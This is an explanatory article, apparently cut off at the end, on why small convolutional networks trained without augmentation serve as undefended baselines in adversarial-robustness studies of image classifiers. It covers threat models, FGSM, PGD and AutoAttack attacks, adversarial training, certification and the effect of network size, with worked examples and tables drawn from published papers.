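# Small convolutional networks as undefended baselines in robustness studies

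## What is an undefended baseline, and how is its robustness measured?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its robustness is the degree to which that label stays correct when the picture changes slightly without changing what it shows. Robustness is widely studied because neural networks with excellent scores on ordinary pictures fail on altered copies that a person can hardly tell from the originals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe these altered copies, called adversarial examples, as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes, which the network misclassifies with high confidence.

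An undefended model is a classifier trained only to be accurate on ordinary data. Papers also call it vanilla, standard or naturally trained, and it is often a small convolutional network. A defence is anything a researcher adds to a classifier's training, architecture or input handling to help it resist input changes that cause errors. Judging a defence requires comparison with a classifier that lacks it, and an undefended model used for this comparison is a baseline. The baseline is matched if it shares the defended model's architecture, data and training recipe and lacks only the defence.

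### The pictures and the network

Two public data sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, recur throughout this literature. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each a 28×28 grid of grey values from 0 to 255 (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. CIFAR-10, the harder of the two, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, spread evenly over ten classes of animals and vehicles (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each is a 32×32 colour image, stored as 32×32×3 = 3,072 numbers. Robustness studies usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

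The example network classifies CIFAR-10 images using three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, followed by an output layer for the ten classes. A filter is a small block of weights. In the first layer, each filter covers 3×3 pixels in all three colour channels, so it has 27 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a small example, a filter with two weights, 1 and −1, that detects vertical edges. When this filter slides across a picture of a black bar on white, the result is 0 wherever neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 at the edge from white to black, and −1 at the edge from black to white. In a real network, the weights are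 set by training.

Without padding, a 3×3 filter cannot be centred on a border pixel, so the first layer would shrink a 32×32 image to 30×30. Adding a one-pixel border of zeros around the image prevents this. The course notes in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks* give the output width as (W − F + 2P)/S + 1, where W is the input width, F is the filter width, P is the padding and S is the step in pixels. Here the output width is (32 − 3 + 2)/1 + 1 = 32.

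After each convolution, the network applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear function. Max pooling then divides each grid into 2×2 squares and keeps only the largest number in each. This halves the width and height each time, from 32 to 16, 8 and then 4.

| Layer | Output after pooling | Weights + biases | Parameters |
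|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 32 filters | 16×16×32 | 3·3·3·32 + 32 | 896 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 8×8×64 | 3·3·32·64 + 64 | 18,496 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 4×4×128 | 3·3·64·128 + 128 | 73,856 |
| Output, ten classes | 10 | 2,048·10 + 10 | 20,490 |
| Total | | | 113,738 |

The network has so few weights because each filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image. Before pooling, the first layer produces 32×32×32 = 32,768 numbers. If each of these had its own weight for each of the 3,072 inputs, that layer alone would need about 100 million weights. Numbers in deeper layers depend on larger patches of the original image, up to 22×22 pixels for each of the 2,048 numbers that reach the output layer.

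The output layer returns ten numbers, the logits, one for each class, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the number assigned to the correct class. If the first class is correct the loss is 0.41, and if the third is correct it is 2.41. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average of this loss over the n training images small:

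$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an image and y its correct label. The network is usually trained by stochastic gradient descent. For a small batch of images, backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each of the 113,738 parameters. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. The formula has no term for images that are close to a training image but not identical to it.

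"Undefended" rules out any extra term of that kind, as well as input filters meant to remove an attacker's changes, detectors that reject suspicious images, and random components added to obstruct an attack. "Without augmentation" rules out training on altered copies of the images, such as shifted, flipped or noisy ones. A network can meet one condition but not the other. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips. The version trained without adversarial examples, which is undefended but augmented, reached 95.2% accuracy. Augmentation affects clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images classified correctly. Krizhevsky lists an early convolutional baseline for CIFAR-10 with 18% test error without augmentation and 11% with it. The effect is smaller on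 MNIST, where LeCun and colleagues list 0.95% error for LeNet-5, a classic small convolutional network, without distorted training copies and 0.8% with them.

### What the attacker may do

Calling a network robust means little without specifying what it is robust against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every study to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

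An attacker's capabilities are usually expressed as a set S of allowed perturbations, where a perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each value in the image. The set contains every δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Studies measure size in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 measure, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

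The two norms allow very different perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, sets the budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by about 3% of its range. The ℓ2 size of that perturbation is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker who changes only one value may shift it by half its range, about sixteen times as far as the ℓ∞ budget allows. Testing a defence under one norm therefore does not establish that it is robust under the other.

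The budget has to be small enough that an image's true label doesn't change. On MNIST, where nearly every pixel is ink or blank, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and noted that people can still read the altered digits easily. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that budget.

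Real attackers need not stay within the bounds set by any of these norms. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited and that success within them does not imply robustness in more realistic settings. They still defend using these threat models because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

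A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the defence, and can compute gradients through the whole system. A black-box attacker knows less, perhaps only the network's answers to queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker constructs adversarial examples against a substitute network and then tries them on the target. This often works even when the two networks differ in architecture and training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend that a study assume the attacker fully knows the defence, following a principle cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers under the same budget, but robustness to black-box attackers does not imply robustness to white-box ones.

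### Robust accuracy

Once the threat model fixes S, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network f still classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum makes this a worst-case measure, since an image counts as wrong if even one allowed δ causes an error. Because δ = 0 is always allowed, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

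Researchers cannot compute that minimum by checking every perturbation. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and each may change by up to 8, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 variants. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known exact method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead use attacks, which search S for one harmful δ per image. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is, because a better search might have succeeded.

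An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 500 of the 800. Robust accuracy is then at most 30%. If a second attack succeeds on 120 of the remaining 300 images, the bound falls to 18%, and later attacks that fail cannot raise it. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no adversarial example exists around a given image. According to Croce and colleagues, these bounds often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

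### Searching with gradients

Most attacks search for a misclassified image by trying to raise the loss, which changes smoothly enough to guide the search, whereas the predicted label changes in jumps. These attacks use gradients of the loss as training does, but they change the image to raise the loss while keeping the network's parameters fixed.

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient:

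$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Suppose three pixels have values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.99, the gradient of the loss at these pixels is 0.7, −0.1 and 0.02, and the budget is ε = 0.03. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign gives 0.53, 0.17 and 1.02. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so implementations clip the result to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. This brings the third pixel back to 1.00. Based on the gradient, the loss should rise by 0.7×0.03 + 0.1×0.03 + 0.02×0.01, or about 0.024, of which 0.021 comes from the first pixel. The other two pixels still move as far as they can because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately. The perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.01) has a size of 0.03 in ℓ∞, about 0.044 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ0.

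If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack. For a real network it is an approximation, and Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed to be fast, not optimal. Even so, at ε = 0.3 it reduced the accuracy of a small MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

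$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. In the three-pixel example, a first step with α = 0.01 would take the second pixel from 0.20 to 0.19. If the gradient at the new point were positive, the next step would move the pixel back up, whereas FGSM would have moved it straight to 0.17. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the region. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so the attack could reach the edge of the region with steps left to move along it. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images, the final loss values clustered tightly, which they took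 as evidence that no gradient-based method would do much better.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a softmax value very close to 1, the computed gradient can round to zero and the attack stops moving, which is an example of gradient masking. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. The first is a version of PGD that still uses cross-entropy but adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls. The second uses the same search with a different loss, which compares logits with one another and divides by the spread among the largest, so multiplying every logit by ten does not change the loss. It targets nine wrong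 classes in turn, which is all of them on CIFAR-10. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the network's outputs on up to 5,000 trial inputs per image.

Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They present it as a minimum test for a new defence, so Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence they target.

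### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

E is the average over the data. For each batch, PGD first looks for a perturbation of every image that raises the loss under the current parameters, and the usual update then lowers the loss on those perturbed images. If S contains only the zero perturbation, the maximum disappears and leaves ordinary training, so the undefended baseline is the case ε = 0. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the parameters at the worst-case image if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither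 condition holds for a network with ReLUs. The practical argument for the method is that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an earlier version of adversarial training that gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples. They distinguish this from ordinary data augmentation, which adds inputs that are likely to appear in the test set, such as shifted images. Adversarial examples almost never occur naturally, but they are useful because they expose flaws in the network's decision rule.

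### Perturbations that nobody chose

Blur, noise and fog also cause errors, but no attacker selects them to fool a particular network. Researchers call them common corruptions and score them differently from adversarial attacks. Croce and colleagues compute plain accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over corruption types and severity levels.

An average can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it. A good worst-case score also doesn't establish how accurate a network is on foggy images, because common corruptions such as fog are usually easy to see and can change an image by far more than the budget ε.

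Random noise is a weak test of robustness, even within the same budget. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, including the gradient, so the effects of individual pixels tend to cancel. In the three-pixel example, ignoring clipping, randomly adding or subtracting 0.03 at each pixel would leave the predicted loss unchanged on average, while the FGSM step changes every pixel in the direction that increases the loss.

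## Why start from a small convolutional network trained without augmentation?

Robustness researchers often reused one another's small networks. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the softmax outputs of a first. They tested it on two convolutional classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and reported that on one of them it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner, who later broke this defence, copied both networks' architectures and training settings. Their CIFAR-10 network overfitted, classifying 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of held-out ones, when the best classifiers of the time reached 95%. Augmentation is a common remedy for overfitting, but Carlini and Wagner left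 it out because the original study hadn't used it and they wanted a like-for-like comparison.

Shared software spread the habit further. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes reference attacks and argues that results from private implementations are not comparable, since a good score may come from a robust model or a badly coded attack. In *MULDEF*, Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues (2018) took their MNIST network from CleverHans and adapted their CIFAR-10 network from Carlini and Wagner's, for a defence that trains up to five networks and picks one at random for each image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe their five-layer MNIST network simply as standard. Eight years later, Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder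 Expansions*, still started from a similar MNIST network to test a form of adversarial training that requires less computation.

| Study | Data | Layers | Clean accuracy | Stated augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected, output | 99.5% | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected, output | 80% | none |
| Srisakaokul and colleagues | MNIST | 3 convolutional, output | 98–99% | – |
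| Srisakaokul and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected, output | 76–80% | – |
| Athalye and colleagues | MNIST | 5 in total | 99.3% | – |
| Johnson and Rim | MNIST | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 99.48% | – |

The MNIST networks may not be interchangeable, even though they all score between 98% and 99.5%. Srisakaokul and colleagues tried several undefended MNIST networks with about the same clean accuracy and noticed that some were more robust than others. Their defence scored substantially higher when they built it on one of the more robust networks.

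Other recent papers follow the same practice. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses an MNIST network with two convolutional layers as the target for FGSM and PGD. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes its starting point only as a convolutional network trained on MNIST for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

### What a small network makes easier

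Robustness experiments multiply the computation needed for training. Johnson and Rim estimate that training one network against a 40-step attack takes about as much computation as training forty undefended ones. The three-layer example network from the previous section needs about 10.3 million multiplications to classify one CIFAR-10 image. With ten times as many filters in every layer, it would need about 950 million, because each filter in the deeper layers would also have ten times as many inputs. With the smaller network, a researcher can more easily repeat the whole experiment with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images.

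The MULDEF results show why repetition matters. Srisakaokul and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and reported averages. One table lists their undefended CIFAR-10 network once for each of three attacks, with clean accuracies of 79.78%, 77.52% and 76.20%. The network's training doesn't involve the attack, so the 3.6-point gap presumably comes from retraining. In the FGSM and PGD experiments, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 2.65 and 3.02 points, both less than that gap. Without a measure of spread, a reader can't tell how much of the drop the defence caused.

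Gradient attacks also need a usable gradient. Backpropagation multiplies factors together layer by layer, so if every layer halved the gradient, three layers would leave an eighth of it and fifty would leave less than one part in a million billion. Athalye and colleagues list vanishing and exploding gradients among the reasons attacks fail on defences that are not robust. But they trace the problem largely to defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. This supports leaving out the defence more than it supports keeping the network small. Ordinary residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its own input, can be very deep and still have gradients that an attacker can use.

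Formal verification is a stronger reason to start with a small network. If the allowed perturbations can push a ReLU's input to either side of zero, an exact verifier may have to consider both cases, and n such units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten units give about a thousand, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, note that the worst-case computation for exact methods grows exponentially with network size. Demonstrations can therefore be modest. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification method for convolutional networks, checks an MNIST image of a 6 and finds no adversarial example at a perturbation size of 0.2, but at 0.3 the network can mistake the digit for a 5.

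Verifiers that need less compute replace each ReLU with looser constraints. Suppose a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. The usual linear relaxation allows any output between the ReLU and a straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3), so at an input of 1, where the true output is 1, it allows anything from 1 to 1.5. The verifier must then rule out errors based on outputs that the real unit never produces, and the slack can build up from layer to layer. Maleki and colleagues tighten the relaxation by adding constraints that link selected pairs of units. On a small network, the verifier's lower bound and the attack's upper bound may be close enough to give a precise estimate of robust accuracy.

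Training the baseline without augmentation keeps the source of any robustness clear. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), whose base model is a small network for Fashion-MNIST, treats training on noisy copies of the images as an established defence and compares its method with it. If the baseline were also trained on noisy copies, it would already include one of the defences being tested.

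Small networks can still be trained with augmentation, regularisation or a defence. Srisakaokul and colleagues borrowed a CIFAR-10 design and added more dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and a penalty on large weights. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) combines a small MNIST network with random shifts, blanked-out patches, dropout and weight decay. Maleki and colleagues used no augmentation for their small MNIST networks but flipped and cropped the images for CIFAR-10. *ZOBA* (2026), a paper on an optimisation algorithm, uses an MNIST network close to Carlini and Wagner's but trains it with defensive distillation. That network is therefore defended, although its 98.87% test accuracy looks ordinary.

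### Where small networks mislead

Athalye and colleagues call MNIST "a much easier task than CIFAR-10". When a defence's inventors had tested it on both MNIST and a larger data set, Athalye and colleagues attacked it only on the larger one.

MNIST allows a network to remove some perturbations by thresholding individual pixels. Mądry and colleagues found this when they inspected the network they had trained against PGD. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter ignores neighbouring pixels and computes ReLU(αx − β), which is zero for every pixel below a threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a blank pixel that an attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 still gives zero, so the first layer removes that change. An ink pixel that the attacker lowers from 1 to 0.7 gives 0.2, which still registers as ink.

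Thresholding works on MNIST because nearly all of its pixels are either ink or blank. In a colour photograph, intermediate values carry much of the detail, so a threshold would remove that detail along with the perturbation. Even on MNIST, thresholds didn't fully explain the robustness. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image.

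On CIFAR-10, low clean accuracy caps robust accuracy, at 80% for Carlini and Wagner's network. A small baseline also distorts comparisons with larger defended networks. After PGD training, the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, about eight points below its matched baseline's 95.2%. Compared with an 80% baseline, adversarial training would seem to raise clean accuracy by about seven points. By 2018 Athalye and colleagues had moved to a wide residual network with 95% accuracy for CIFAR-10, but they kept the five-layer network for MNIST.

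Findings about how a network works are especially hard to generalize. Johnson and Rim use the fact that a ReLU network behaves as one linear map plus a constant as long as the same units stay active. Their method uses the pattern of active units to compute a few directions in which they expect the network to be most sensitive, at most L − 1 for a plain ReLU network with L layers. Removing these directions from adversarial perturbations on MNIST lowered the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. This is good evidence that the directions matter in that network, but little evidence about a deep network on large photographs. Johnson and Rim don't claim that the approximation stays accurate enough on higher-resolution data.

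### The capacity experiment

Network size alone can also change results. A network's capacity is how complex a function it can represent, and researchers usually vary it by changing the width or depth. Mądry and colleagues expected, on geometric grounds, that robust classification would need more capacity than ordinary classification.

In a toy dataset of two-pixel images, class A contains (0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2), and class B contains (0.6, 0.5). A straight line separates the classes, since the two pixels sum to less than 1 in class A and more than 1 in class B. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, they can move each image anywhere within a square with sides of 0.2. The squares don't overlap, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, but no straight line separates the A squares from the B square. The boundary must bend, as in a rule that assigns class B only when the first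 pixel exceeds 0.45 and the second exceeds 0.35.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a network that had 2 filters in its first convolutional layer, 4 in its second and 8 units in a fully connected layer. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and compared ordinary training with training on FGSM and PGD examples at ε = 0.1. Under ordinary training, larger networks were significantly more robust to one-step attacks. Under PGD training, the smallest networks failed to converge and collapsed to predicting one class, even though ordinary training succeeded at the same size. The adversarial training loss fell as capacity grew.

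The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a residual network, labeled "simple", with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. Both networks were trained with random crops and flips, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size in unaugmented networks. The accuracies below are for the full test set, with white-box attacks at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
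|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Ordinary training left networks of both sizes with almost no resistance to PGD, and even the wide network's 3.5% accuracy under attack is doubtful. When Mądry and colleagues made PGD examples on one ordinarily trained wide network and tested them on an independently trained copy, the copy's accuracy was 0.0%. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack, so the direct attack probably missed adversarial examples for the few images the network still classified correctly.

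After FGSM training, both networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, but their accuracy fell to zero under PGD. Mądry and colleagues connect this to label leaking, in which a network overfits to the examples a weak attack produces, and they take label leaking as a sign of insufficient capacity. The table gives little support to the capacity interpretation, because the pattern persists in a network ten times as wide.

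PGD training worked at both sizes, and the extra width mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, the simple network lost 13.3 points and the wide one lost 7.9. Their accuracies under the 20-step attack differed by only 2.1 points, and the simple network kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy, 55% against 52%. There is only one figure for each setting and no spread over seeds, so such small differences deserve little weight, and the collapse of the smallest MNIST networks deserves much more.

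A network large enough to serve as an undefended baseline may be too small to test a defence. The baseline only has to learn the ordinary task, which the smallest MNIST networks could do. A researcher who had tried adversarial training only on those networks would have rejected a method that works on larger ones.

The network size needed for PGD training depends on the data. On MNIST, a network with 32 and 64 filters was sufficient. After PGD training at ε = 0.3, it kept 89.3% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack with 20 restarts. Mądry and colleagues call this network large, though it looks small beside a residual network. If its convolutions preserve the image size, its hidden layer of 1,024 units has about 3.2 million weights, compared with 1,568 in the hidden layer of their smallest network. The three-layer CIFAR-10 example has only 113,738 parameters in total, and its task is harder.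 The capacity experiment includes no CIFAR-10 network of that kind, so a researcher testing a defence on one should first check that it can learn from PGD examples, and widen it if it can't.

### Size and robustness since 2025

Recent studies also link size with robustness, but they measure different things. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that the average attack success rate on image models falls by about 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The rate approaches 50% for ResNet50, a common residual network, and is below 15% for the much larger DINOv2-G. The average covers random perturbations, masks and common corruptions, among other tests, but not PGD. An undefended model can improve steadily on such inputs as it gets larger and still have almost no accuracy under a gradient attack such as PGD.

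*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports that larger models are more robust in a synthetic setting, where a model infers a task from examples in its input. Under attack, a model needs more examples to keep its error at a fixed level, and the number of extra examples is roughly proportional to the square of the perturbation size. Across five capacities and eight random seeds, larger models needed fewer extra examples. The result does not cover images or convolutional networks.

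The closest parallel to the CIFAR-10 table comes from text search. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that no scaling law accurately described the adversarial robustness of models that had never trained on attacks. After adversarial training, robustness followed a smooth curve as the models grew. Measuring only the undefended models would have revealed little about how model size affects the defence.

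## How badly does an undefended network fail?

A small network that misclassifies about one MNIST digit in a hundred can misclassify four in five after an attacker adjusts the pixels. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, measured this on a network with two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, and two fully connected layers. They trained it once normally and once with a defence that lowers a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss. The same calculation lets them certify individual images as robust. They also used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in MNIST's format) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). The table converts their error rates to accuracies, with attack budgets in ℓ∞.

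| Data | ε | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 98.93% | 49.99% | 18.32% | 0% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Defended | 98.20% | 96.07% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 90.64% | 22.02% | 18.15% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Defended | 78.27% | 68.75% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Ordinary | 83.99% | 37.79% | 16.57% | 0% |
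| SVHN | 0.01 | Defended | 79.62% | 66.72% | 66.26% | 59.33% |

The zeros in the last column mean that the method could not certify any test image, not that every image has an adversarial example. On MNIST, the undefended network's true robust accuracy lies between 0% and 18.32%, while the defended network's lies between 94.18% and 95.89%. Wong and Kolter found that, after defended training, few ReLUs in any layer of the MNIST network had inputs that could fall on either side of zero, where the relaxation is loose. Ordinary training has no term that reduces the number of such ReLUs, and it produced much looser bounds. The bounds are tighter for a shallow network. An undefended network with a single hidden layer, which recognised human activities from smartphone data, had a certified accuracy of 18.44% and a PGD accuracy of 36.18% at ε = 0.05.

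Wong and Kolter also looked for the largest budget at which they could certify each image. For correctly classified MNIST digits, this was around 0.007 in the undefended network (less than two of the 255 steps between black and white) and 0.1 in the defended one. PGD fooled the undefended network on most digits at 0.1, so the nearest adversarial example for those digits is between about 0.007 and 0.1 away, a fourteenfold range.

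Even less accuracy remains on CIFAR-10, where the ordinarily trained networks of Mądry and colleagues kept less than 5% under PGD at 8/255. The top-ranked network on RobustBench, from 2024, keeps 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same budget and has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. RobustBench's undefended entry has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, about one point higher. This gap may well understate how much the defence reduces clean accuracy, because the defended network is much larger and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. An undefended network with the same advantages could be more accurate than the current entry.

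### How the attack changes the baseline's score

The undefended MNIST network had an accuracy of 49.99% under FGSM but only 18.32% under PGD, while the defended network's accuracy was almost the same under both attacks. Using only FGSM would therefore understate the benefit of the defence, whereas researchers usually worry that a weak attack will overstate it. The measured gain would be 46 percentage points instead of 78 on MNIST, and 29 instead of 50 on SVHN.

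The stronger attack, PGD, also removed most of the difference in scores between data sets. Under FGSM, the undefended MNIST network scored 12 points higher than the SVHN one and 28 points higher than the Fashion-MNIST one, but under PGD all three scored between 16% and 19%. The similar PGD scores don't indicate similar robustness, because the attack on SVHN had only a tenth of the budget.

Two undefended networks can score very differently even with the same data set, norm, budget and type of attack. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) ran PGD with 100 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.1 on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with the architecture used by Mądry and colleagues. It kept 55.8% accuracy, three times as much as Wong and Kolter's network, although their clean accuracies were similar (99.1% and 98.93%). The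 gap could come from the architecture, the training or the attack settings. Rusak and Schott's network kept 73.2% under an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, which allows a different set of changes.

### Beyond a single budget

Accuracy at a single perturbation budget is a poor way to rank undefended networks, because the budget is often large enough to bring all of their accuracies close to zero. Suppose three networks classify the same five images correctly. For each network and image, let d be the size of the smallest change to the image that causes an error.

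| Network | d for each image | Accuracy at ε = 0.015 | At ε = 0.045 | At ε = 0.1 | Median d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.02 |
| B | 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0.06 |
| C | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.05 |

At ε = 0.1, all three networks have 0% accuracy, although B withstands changes about three times as large as A does. Plotting accuracy against budget shows this difference. It also shows that A beats C at the smallest budget and loses to it at the next, so neither is more robust at every budget. The median minimum distance summarizes the curve in one number, roughly the budget at which half the images have failed. It remains informative when accuracy at the chosen budget is zero, but it hides the extremes. C's median is more than twice A's, even though the image that fails at the smallest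 distance is one of C's.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, summarise the curve by its area instead:

$$R = \frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

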